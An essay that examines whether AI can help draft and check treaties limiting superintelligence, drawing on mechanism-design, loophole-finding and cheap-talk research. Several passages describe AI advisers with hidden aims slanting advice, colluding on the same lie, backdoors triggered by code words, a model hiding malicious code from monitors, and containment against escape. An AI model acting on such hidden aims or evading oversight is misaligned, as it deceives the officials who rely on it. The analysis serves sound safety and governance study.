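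### Rules that AI has already designed

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulated economy in *The AI Economist* (2021), where one AI set taxes while AI workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The tax-setting AI tried to make the economy both productive and equal. It found the best tax rates in a simple version where economists already knew them. In the complex version, it did better than the standard alternatives, although the workers learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another.

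Its solution was odd, though. Everyone faced a marginal tax rate above 50%, and people on lower incomes faced the highest rates, up to 80%. A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), presents the project as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies in the real world.

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people vote on an AI's rule for dividing a common fund. Four players received coins in each round, often with one player starting with more than the rest, and decided how many to put into the fund, which then grew by 60%. The researchers trained the AI to win votes from neural networks that imitated human players. New human players then tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

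The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against shares proportional to the coins each player put in. It won 54.5% against the strongest rival, which rewarded players for the fraction of their own coins they contributed. The AI's rule was similar but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It also won 63.3% against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. But when starting wealth was most unequal, players showed no clear preference between the AI's rule and the strongest rival.

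A later experiment was closer to the problem of sharing benefits under a treaty, because the common pool could run out. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested rules on 160 groups of four people. Each round, a rule divided money from the pool among the players, who chose how much to return. Under equal shares, only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. When shares depended on how much each player had returned, 60% lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. Under the AI's rule, 65% lasted, more than half of them with all four still taking part. Players also earned about 150% more than under the best simple rule. The AI often stopped giving money to players who returned too little, but only briefly.

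Temporary exclusion might also suit a treaty, since a country that permanently loses the treaty's benefits has no reason to start complying again. But governments can hide resources, withdraw from a treaty or threaten whoever enforces it, and the players in the game had no such options.

Language models can now write such rules as readable programs. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) used them to design auctions in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*. Some of the programs would have rewarded bidders for lying, so a human-written step corrected each program before the researchers scored it. The corrections could reduce performance, but the system still rediscovered several auction rules that economists had worked out by hand.

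### What a proof leaves out

The second-price auction is a famous success of mechanism design. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an object is worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Ben, and both bid honestly, offering what it is worth to them. Ann wins and pays 8. Her own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she would still pay 8 if she bid 9, and if she bid less than 8 she would lose an object she wanted at that price. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to him. Economists have proved that no bidder can do better than by bidding honestly, whatever the others bid.

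Now suppose Ann promises Ben 3 if he bids 0. She wins and pays the seller nothing. After paying Ben, she is 5 better off than before, he is 3 better off, and the seller has lost 8. The proof is still correct, because neither bidder could have gained by lying alone, but its assumption that they would act separately was false.

A cap on training runs can fail in the same way. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and engineers prove that their monitoring system stops every run at that point. A developer trains a model with 9×10²³ FLOP, saves it, and registers a "new" run that continues from the saved copy. After ten runs, the engineers' proof still holds because no run has exceeded the cap, but the model has received 9×10²⁴ FLOP of training, nine times the limit the treaty was meant to place on any model.

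The drafters could count all the training a model has ever received. The developer might then train several models separately and use their outputs to train another, and the drafters would have to decide which models' training to count. Each amendment can come with a valid proof, but none of the proofs can show that the drafters have thought of every way to build a powerful model.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) used it to translate 20 papers on economics and computation into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The library has nearly a million lines. People don't have to read the proofs, but they still have to check that each formal statement matches the original claim in the paper, and Garg reports that mistakes are most common there.

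Law is harder to translate into formal rules than economics, because it isn't written in equations. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that searches tax law for loopholes, and reports that turning legal rules into formal ones was the main bottleneck. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o detected an inconsistency in American tax law with only one of three prompting methods. The paper suggests that language models should translate the law and a separate logic program should check it. Newer models may translate better, but a treaty's drafters would still have to confirm that the formal version of "training run" covers everything they want to control.

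### Simulations and small trials

A simulation can drop some of a proof's assumptions, for instance by letting the bidders collude. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model set taxes for 100 simulated workers with incomes based on American census data. The taxes achieved about 90% of the best achievable welfare. But the workers could only choose how many hours to work, while real workers can also emigrate or hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's ranking of tax policies likewise depends on how the researchers measured welfare and which actions they left out.

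The rules of a simulation also shape its results. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) warns that researchers often treat these rules as background and credit the outcome to the simulated people. Treaty designers will learn nothing about theft from a simulation in which governments can hide chips but can't steal each other's models.

Test runs can also miss the clauses that matter most. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five AI agents share a simulated fishery, write its laws as programs, and try each law on a copy of the fishery before voting. When fish were plentiful, making laws seemed to help. The share of communities that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the fishery could not feed everyone,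 the share rose only from zero to 2.5%.

Some proposed laws would have expelled one member to save the others. AI voters approved these laws 8% of the time when the test run showed which member would be expelled immediately. They approved them 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so the test run showed no effects. A gap remained even when the voters were shown the full program. Human negotiators may behave differently, but a treaty's emergency clauses pose the same problem, because a simulation of ordinary years would never trigger them. Designers should simulate the conditions that would trigger every penalty and pause.

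Trials with people reveal mistaken assumptions about human behaviour. In the 2022 voting experiment, Koster's team also trained an AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. The resulting rule paid mostly the poorer players, so the richest stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. Human players preferred the AI trained on imitations of real people to this one, by 57.2% to 42.8%.

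Governments could first try an inspection schedule at a few data centres, or a voting rule on minor decisions. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may try to influence the final rules if they know their behaviour will shape them. A government might comply perfectly during a trial to win lighter inspections later. A trial also reveals little about what governments would do if cheating could bring them a decisive advantage.

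### Setting AI to find the loopholes

Designers could instead reward an AI for beating the rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 of these on real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed, and reopened the loopholes. They then trained a language model to get the best outcome it could under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes.

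The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real corrections had closed, and 91% of the strategies it found matched one of those loopholes. Its training data may have included some of these cases. But it also found about 52% of the loopholes the researchers had planted in invented systems, so memory can't explain all of its results. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed its first success but barely reduced the number of loopholes it found.

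The researchers added a correction each time the model found a loophole. In five systems they continued for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding more. Many corrections addressed the wording of a trick but left the underlying weakness in place. This resembles the split training runs, where a ban on continuing from a saved model would leave other routes open.

If a treaty had five serious loopholes and a search had an independent 61% chance of finding each one, it would have less than a 10% chance of finding them all. A second independent search would raise this to 44%, but two similar models would probably miss some of the same loopholes. Passing such a search is therefore weak evidence that a treaty is safe. The search is much more useful when it finds a loophole, because the drafters learn exactly what to fix.

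Someone also has to tell real loopholes from false ones. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), two AI models devised tax schemes from the law and facts behind 36 known ones, and a tax expert graded the results. One model produced 11 schemes that fully worked and the other produced 7. One of these schemes appeared to be new. It used a fund holding two investments designed so that one would lose about as much as the other gained. The fund sold the losing investment while one taxpayer held the largest share, then took money from other investors before selling the winning one. For tax purposes, most of the loss went to the first taxpayer and most of the gain went to the others.

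Blair-Stanek and colleagues also changed one step in each known scheme so that the scheme could not work. Three newer models still called between 12 and 20 of the 36 broken schemes viable. Today's models are stronger, but these errors show why a long list of suspected loopholes can be a burden to check. Experts had needed at least nine hours to construct and verify each of the original schemes, and many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, checking a few dozen suspected loopholes in a treaty would be cheap, but checking thousands would not. Having the AI check its own list would not solve this, because the model in Liu and colleagues' experiments recognised only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative.

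### A treaty that gets one real test

All four tests would work better if designers could watch the finished treaty operate many times. If a rule survives 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. Nobody can try out a treaty on superintelligence 300 times. Conditions would also change during the one real trial, because governments would search the rules for weaknesses, perhaps with better AI than the designers had used.

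A failure might also leave nobody able to correct it. The $80 million fine deters a company only if somebody can collect it afterwards. If the secret run produces a superintelligence that obeys the company, courts may be unable to enforce anything against the company, and if the superintelligence obeys nobody, the company and the courts are both in danger. Later penalties can therefore deter small violations, but the treaty has to physically prevent anyone from training a superintelligence, for instance by controlling the chips.

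People also adopt ordinary institutions without testing them and fix them later. American law on generic medicines dates from 1984, and for years drug companies could use it to delay a cheaper rival repeatedly, by 30 months each time. In 2003 Congress limited them to one such delay. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that deals paying rivals to stay off the market could be challenged under competition law. Liu and colleagues note that bills against some other tactics were still pending in 2026. Patients overpaid in the meantime, but the country was still able to amend the law.

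This defence works well for most of a treaty, because governments could live with an unfair formula for sharing benefits or a clumsy inspection schedule for some years and then change it. It works poorly for a rule whose first serious failure would let someone build an uncontrollable AI. But refusing an untested treaty would leave the world with a race to superintelligence, which is also untested. The lack of a test is therefore a reason to make a treaty easy to correct, but not a reason to reject it unless the alternative is safer.

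### Rules that people can check and change

Designers can give up some performance for rules that people understand, and sometimes they lose little. After studying the AI's policy for the common pool, Koster and colleagues wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. The simpler rule sustained the pool equally well, and players liked it more. But simple rules are easier to plan around. To limit this, inspectors might publish the odds of a visit to each site, which anybody can check against the record, and keep the dates random.

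Governments could adopt new rules in stages, as in MIRI's plan to begin with declarations and limited inspections, so that the first failures are ones they can recover from. They should agree beforehand what counts as success at each stage, because otherwise a government that wants to move on can explain away a bad result. Staging takes time, though, and developers could still train dangerous models during the early stages. If superintelligence seemed only a year away, it would be safer to pause development first and test the other rules during the pause.

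Review clauses require the parties to reconsider a treaty's rules on a fixed date. If the treaty lapses when they can't agree, any government can end it by refusing to renew. If it continues unchanged, a government that benefits from a flaw in the rules can preserve that flaw by refusing to negotiate. For limits on AI training, continuing is the safer default, since an unnecessary delay is usually easier to recover from than a superintelligence that nobody can control.

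Reviews can also come too early. In Karten and colleagues' simulated economy, a planner that changed taxes every 8 steps reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, compared with 90% for one that waited 128 steps. The runs with frequent changes were also shorter, which may explain some of the difference. But workers needed about 120 steps to adjust fully to new taxes, so earlier results would have misled the planner. Governments might likewise need several years to learn how to exploit an inspection scheme, so a first year without problems would be weak evidence that the scheme will still work in its fifth.

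Governments shouldn't have to wait several years for a review to fix a dangerous flaw. A treaty could let either government tighten a limit immediately but require both to agree before loosening it. A hostile government might use this power to hold back its rival, so the tighter limit could expire after six months unless an independent panel confirmed it. The panel might make mistakes too, but it would be judging a particular danger with evidence that the treaty's designers could not have had.

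## Does using AI for politics avoid having to trust it?

A panel reviewing a treaty's limits would probably want an AI's opinion before it ruled, and so would the governments on either side. That is awkward for anyone who likes the coordination thesis because it seems to avoid relying on AI. Yudkowsky's argument against accepting a pivotal plan from an AI runs roughly like this:

1. If people can't tell whether a plan is sound, accepting it means trusting its author.
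2. People can't tell whether a plan is sound if it depends on knowledge that its author has and they lack.
3. A plan that ends the acute risk period must depend on such knowledge, because otherwise people would already have carried it out.
4. So anyone who accepts such a plan from an AI is trusting the AI.

The coordination thesis contradicts step 3, since people may have failed to carry out a plan only because they haven't agreed on it. For instance, negotiators can read MIRI's draft treaty. If AI only helps get such a treaty adopted, it seems nobody has to trust the AI.

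But step 1 applies to more than plans. A president who signs a treaty also accepts that this draft is better than the others, that the rival will probably comply and that now is the time to sign. Suppose human experts have written ten readable treaties, and an AI adviser has a hidden preference for the one that monitors AI systems least. The adviser only has to recommend that treaty, and a president who follows the recommendation without being able to check it is trusting the adviser. So using AI for politics avoids having to trust it only where people can check the help it gives, including its recommendations.

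### What the help does to the person checking it

When an AI writes a formal proof, a separate program can check every step, and how impressive the proof looks doesn't affect the result. Engineers can test a seal for a data centre by paying people to break it. Advice is harder to check because it influences the person judging it. If a briefing makes a weak case look strong, the president may approve it because of the flaw that should have led to its rejection.

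| Help from AI | How people could check it | Can the AI's output sway the check? | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheckable facts, such as a chip count | Count again | No | That the AI left out nothing important |
| Verification equipment | Pay people to defeat it | Hardly | That the testers missed no hidden flaw |
| Treaty drafts | Read the clauses and search for loopholes | Partly, if the AI also explains them | Forecasts of how the treaty will work |
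| Mediation | Compare the deal with having none | Partly, because the mediator describes each side to the other | That no better or fairer deal exists |
| Advice | Score the adviser's past forecasts | Yes | Its judgement and aims on questions nobody can score |
| Persuasion | Recheck the claims afterwards | Yes, since it works by changing the judge's mind | Whatever nobody rechecks |

Economists draw a similar distinction. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes. In one, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can verify what they hear. In the other, which economists call "cheap talk", a speaker can lie at no direct cost. Most real communication falls between the two, and the same AI can produce messages near either extreme. A persuasive message made up of a few facts an official can look up is much closer to the top of the table than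 one about what a superintelligence would want.

The row on equipment is less reassuring than it looks. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of life with superhuman AI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Russia or China couldn't find every hidden weakness in a large commercial program. Their experts could reject the program if they found one, but finding none wouldn't prove that there were none. So if an AI helps design inspection equipment, the equipment should be simple enough for engineers on both sides to examine all of it.

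### How much can a biased adviser credibly tell a president?

The adviser in the earlier example of slanted tests reported every result truthfully. An adviser whose statements nobody can verify has more freedom in what to say, but may be believed less. Sobel and Crawford (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such an adviser in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Wolitzky (2024) goes through the standard example, which uses numbers between 0 and 1, in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. A decision about a slowdown can illustrate this example.

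Suppose the right length for a slowdown is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 years, and only the adviser knows what it is. The president wants the slowdown to last exactly that long, while the adviser wants it to last half a year longer. The president knows about this bias. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the slowdown's actual length and the length they want.

The adviser can't credibly give an exact figure. If the president believed it, the adviser would add half a year. A president who expected that would subtract half a year, so the adviser would add a full year, and so on. Vague statements can be credible, because exaggerating would then mean claiming that the right slowdown is much longer than it is, and the adviser doesn't want that either.

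If the adviser's bias is half a year, the president can believe it when it says that the right length is under 1.3 years, between 1.3 and 4.7 years, or above 4.7 years. The president picks the middle of the range the adviser names, which is about 0.7, 3 or 7.3 years. If the right length is exactly on the border between the first two ranges, the adviser wants about 1.8 years, which is halfway between 0.7 and 3, so it is indifferent between those two options. It prefers 0.7 years when the right length is below that border and 3 years when it is above, so it names the correct range.

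The number of believable statements follows from that indifference. On a scale from 0 to 1, call the bias *b*. For the adviser to be indifferent at every border, each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one before. If there are *N* ranges and the first has length *x*, their lengths add up to *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* has to be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if

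2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

Half a year out of ten is a bias of 0.05. The left side is then 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three ranges are possible. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges are impossible, and the president learns nothing.

The next table applies this to several biases. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, and the last column shows what happens if the president lets the adviser choose.

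| Extra slowdown the adviser wants | Most statements the president can believe | Typical error after listening | Typical error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 7 | 0.6 years | 0.1 years |
| 0.5 years | 3 | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 2 | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 2.5 years | 1 (no information) | 2.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 5 years | 1 (no information) | 2.9 years | 5 years |

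A more intelligent adviser wouldn't improve the third column, because the adviser in this model already knows the exact answer and only its bias limits what it can communicate. Likewise, making an AI more intelligent wouldn't help a president who doubts its aims.

The last column is more troubling, because for any bias below about 2.9 years, the president would do better to let the AI decide than to listen warily and then decide. That would tempt a president who can't check the advice, and it would be sensible if the AI's bias were known to be small, but nobody knows an AI's bias that well. If the AI secretly wanted no slowdown whatever the facts, letting it decide would produce a typical error of 5.8 years, twice as large as with no adviser. A president who put the chance of that above about 24%, and otherwise expected a bias of half a year, would do better to ignore the AI and choose a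 five-year slowdown. The model also counts every mistake only as years too many or too few, so it understates the harm of being wrong about a system that could take control.

Some comparisons are more credible than recommendations. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one a customer buys. The customer's value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without advice, the customer buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the customer can believe it, because the seller gains nothing by lying, and the chance of a sale rises to two-thirds. Similarly, if an AI wanted some treaty signed and didn't care which, we could believe it about which of two drafts was better. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, though, because even a slight preference between the goods could determine what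 the seller says. An AI that slightly preferred weak monitoring would say that the draft with weaker monitoring was better.

### Does a second adviser help?

A president who distrusts one adviser can hire another. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two experts who both know the right answer and speak publicly, one after the other, to a decision-maker who knows their biases. If both are biased in the same direction, hearing both is no better than hearing only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both helps unless both are extremists, who reveal nothing. It can help even when neither expert would reveal anything alone. No pair of biased experts reveals the whole truth in every case.

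This supports giving a president one AI that argues for a treaty and one that argues against it. But two systems that disagree on one question can lean the same way on another. An American AI and a Chinese AI might disagree about who gets the chips while both favouring looser controls on AI systems. The second adviser would then add nothing on controls, and the obvious disagreement about chips might make the pair look more independent than they were.

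Shared training could also give rival advisers the same blind spots, as it could with AI delegates in a negotiation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an inspection scheme has a serious flaw, and that each adviser would miss the flaw 30% of the time but never raise a false alarm. If two independent advisers approve the scheme, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2%. If the two always miss the same flaws, it falls only to about 7%, the same as with one adviser, and approval from more such advisers wouldn't lower it further.

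Wolitzky describes a rule that punishes disagreement. If two advisers give different answers, the decision-maker does something that both dislike, so neither can gain by lying while the other is honest. A government could apply this to AI if it could find a response that both systems disliked, perhaps replacing them both. But both could tell the same lie. Two systems with the same hidden aim might do this without communicating, since each could work out what the other was likely to claim.

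Krishna and Morgan mention a simpler remedy, which is to hide from each expert that the other is being consulted. This is difficult with human advisers because they talk to one another. A government could question an isolated copy of an AI and then wipe the copy's memory, although a capable system might guess that it was not the only one being consulted.

A government could also give rival systems thousands of questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistakes. This would be cheap, and I think any government that plans to rely on several AI advisers should do it first. The test would measure shared errors much better than shared aims, because a system with hidden aims has no reason to reveal them on questions whose answers people already know.

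### Trusting an adviser because of its record

Shulman's approach relies on trust. He thinks AI advisers could earn it, and that this would transform politics. To test a model, developers can train it on data that stops in 2021, ask it what happened in 2022 and score its answers. Researchers could then look inside the model to distinguish what it treats as true from what it has learned people like to hear.

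Rival parties could each do this with their own models. If AI systems built by conservatives, progressives, Americans and Chinese all gave the same answer, a voter who didn't understand the technology would have a good reason to believe it. Shulman compares this to scientists of every religion agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived.

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when an AI adviser could have shown President Trump which delays were holding up a vaccine and how a faster one would affect his chances of re-election. A politician could cite well-known AI advice to defend a controversial decision, and would look reckless if they ignored it and things went wrong. Leaders could act on the advice without convincing everybody. Shulman thinks even 5% of voters could have an enormous effect if they switched parties because of such advice.

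The same mechanism could help with a slowdown, since a president who paid for one in lost growth could point to a forecast that the opposition's AI had confirmed. But nobody can yet score a forecast about superintelligence. Shulman's answer is to test the method of reasoning instead:

1. Write a short list of rules for good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether the verdict would change if the two parties swapped places.
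2. Find out which rules lead AI systems to correct answers on questions where people know the truth.
3. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
4. Apply them to the questions that nobody can score.

Science offers some support for this. Shulman says that only around half of the results in prestigious journals may hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, and he says such studies hold up about as often as they should. The rule works without anyone judging the researchers' characters, though it wouldn't stop someone from inventing data. He also mentions an experiment in which researchers at Redwood tried to get safe, working code from GPT-4 while it tried to hide malicious features in the code. They made some progress, but their methods weren't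 perfect.

This is the best of the hopeful proposals because it lets people check some of the AI's advice. Its third step is a limitation, because rules that stop one AI from deceiving people may not stop a more capable one. Shulman hopes for rules strong enough to stop a superintelligence, but nobody has come close to demonstrating them.

Good test questions are also in limited supply. A model can forecast millions of separate lives, but the world has only one economy and one history. Shulman points out that training a model on whether there was a recession in 2008 also reveals a lot about unemployment that year. A long list of forecasts about world politics may therefore contain only a few independent tests.

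A record of accurate forecasts doesn't establish that an adviser has good aims. Suppose a government tests 100 AI advisers on past events. Sixty forecast badly, 36 forecast well and are honest, and four forecast well but have a hidden aim they would pursue only where nobody could check. The government keeps the 40 good forecasters. The four now make up 10% of its candidates, up from 4%. The numbers are invented, but any test that removes incompetent advisers and can't detect disloyal ones will have this effect.

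A developer could also plant the disloyalty deliberately, by training a model to behave normally until it receives a secret code word. Shulman considers this an unsolved problem and wants governments to pay for research on it. Exchanging source code wouldn't rule out such sabotage, because programmers have hidden weaknesses in programs whose code anyone can read. A full history of how the model was made would help more, since each extra record is another place where someone hiding the sabotage might have made a mistake.

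Shulman thinks the hardest case is a negotiation in which one country is well ahead in AI, the situation a treaty would have to deal with. The weaker country can't build an equally good adviser, and the leader won't hand over its best model because its bargaining power comes from that model. As a partial remedy, he suggests that the weaker country use its own AI to cross-examine the leader's, insisting on consistent answers and on experiments planned in advance and filmed. That could work for claims with evidence behind them, because following an argument is often easier than finding it, but it would help less with claims about what a government will want in ten years.

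Leaders may not want honest advisers. People often prefer news that confirms what they believe. Shulman says that a regime using AI to strengthen officials' loyalty could end up with successors who had lost touch with reality, though his best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

### Where Plan A relies on AI advice

The AI Futures Project's scenario needs advisers much like Shulman's. After the deal with China, governments have to solve many problems. In *Introducing Plan A* by Astral Codex Ten, the political will to do this comes from AI forecasters, which voters, politicians and journalists consult before making decisions. The hope is that trustworthy forecasters could convince people that the recommended policies would go well and that the alternatives might be disastrous.

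These forecasters are only a small part of why the deal happens. It happens because the scenario assumes an unusually wise American government, while other countries have to behave as they naturally would. So the scenario doesn't explain, or claim to explain, how AI advice could persuade a government like the US government of 2026.

As long as Plan A holds AI at top-expert level, it relies more on control than on trust. The systems run in guarded data centres, AI from other companies and countries monitors them, and their connection to the outside is so slow that copying a model out would take decades. This is a sensible defence against escape, but it offers much less protection against bad advice. A ten-page briefing would pass through the slow connection almost at once, and an AI adviser would be useless if its advice were kept inside the data centre. The monitoring systems could read the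 briefing first, but they would have to judge it on its merits, as any other reader would.

People in the scenario do eventually trust AI. Around 2040, once they are very certain that AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other ultimate powers, while humans keep control of everyday policy. Under Plan A, then, people still have to work out whether they can trust AI, but coordination gives them about ten years to do it.

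### Can AI speed up agreement?

The head of CeSIA doubts that AI will do much for consensus, however good its advice becomes. He expects it to speed up safety research and some of the groundwork for policy, and to become excellent at forecasting, but he observes that people don't seem to care about forecasts. *AI 2027* was a warning from forecasters with a good record, and most governments carried on as before. He thinks consensus is a human process that research tools won't speed up by default, so automating research would make coordination a tighter bottleneck.

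An agreement could still take years even if AI made the research and drafting much faster. Suppose it takes five years, two for research and drafting and three for meetings, votes and ratification. If AI did the research and drafting ten times faster, the whole process would still take 3.2 years, and it would take three even if that work were instant.

His experience with officials also suggests that a message's source can matter more than its quality. When Anthropic announced the abilities of its Mythos model, people in ministries asked him whether it was just hype, and he had to be the trusted person who told them the underlying trend was real. He thinks policymakers need to hear the same warning several times from people who don't depend on one another. A minister would have little reason to treat repeated warnings from an AI as independent opinions.

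I think he is right that AI can't supply signatures and votes, but too pessimistic about some of the steps before them. Persuasion experiments have found large immediate effects from conversations with AI, though most of the effect faded. Shulman's pandemic example also concerns delays caused by confusion, such as a leader not knowing which office is holding up a decision, and good advice could shorten those delays. Advice would help less where two governments fully understand each other and want different things.

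### Would human-level help be enough?

Yudkowsky assumes that AI must contribute something decisive. Christiano rejects this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks aligned AI could reduce the risk through many ordinary contributions, such as advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating how dangerous unaligned systems would be, and that none has to be decisive by itself.

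This matters for trust because people can check a small contribution more easily than a grand plan, and can undo it if it turns out badly. A demonstration that other laboratories can repeat is near the top of the table above. The protection is weaker if an AI has a persistent hidden aim, since it could slant hundreds of small contributions slightly in the same direction. A reviewer who looked at them one at a time might approve them all.

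*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* also objects to the term "pivotal act" and prefers to speak of an AI defence system against unaligned AI. But it argues that solving alignment still means building an aligned AI capable enough to serve in such a system. On that view, the ordinary contributions Christiano describes change the task, but people would still eventually need to trust a powerful AI.

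Much of the help AI could give in politics requires only human-level ability, in large quantities. Much of the work is reading submissions, comparing possible deals, looking for loopholes and answering legislators' questions, and governments don't have the staff to do enough of it. Even the AI that beat champion debaters lost its advantage once researchers limited it to human speed and length.

Governments also have long experience of biased human advisers. They ask for second opinions, check claims and dismiss people who mislead them. These habits would carry over to AI of about human ability. But human advisers have different biases, which partly cancel out, while copies of one AI would bias all the officials who consult them in the same way.

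Superhuman AI would help most, and require the least trust, on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it could find a better deal that both sides can compare with the old one, a loophole that lawyers can confirm, or a way to break a seal that engineers can test themselves. It would also produce better forecasts and more persuasive arguments, but the more useful it became at these, the further its ability would exceed that of the people judging its advice.

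Timing is another reason to prefer human-level help. Christiano expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk of existential catastrophe each year. If governments wait for a superhuman adviser to bring them together, somebody will have to build one first, which a treaty against superintelligence is supposed to prevent until people know how to make it safe.
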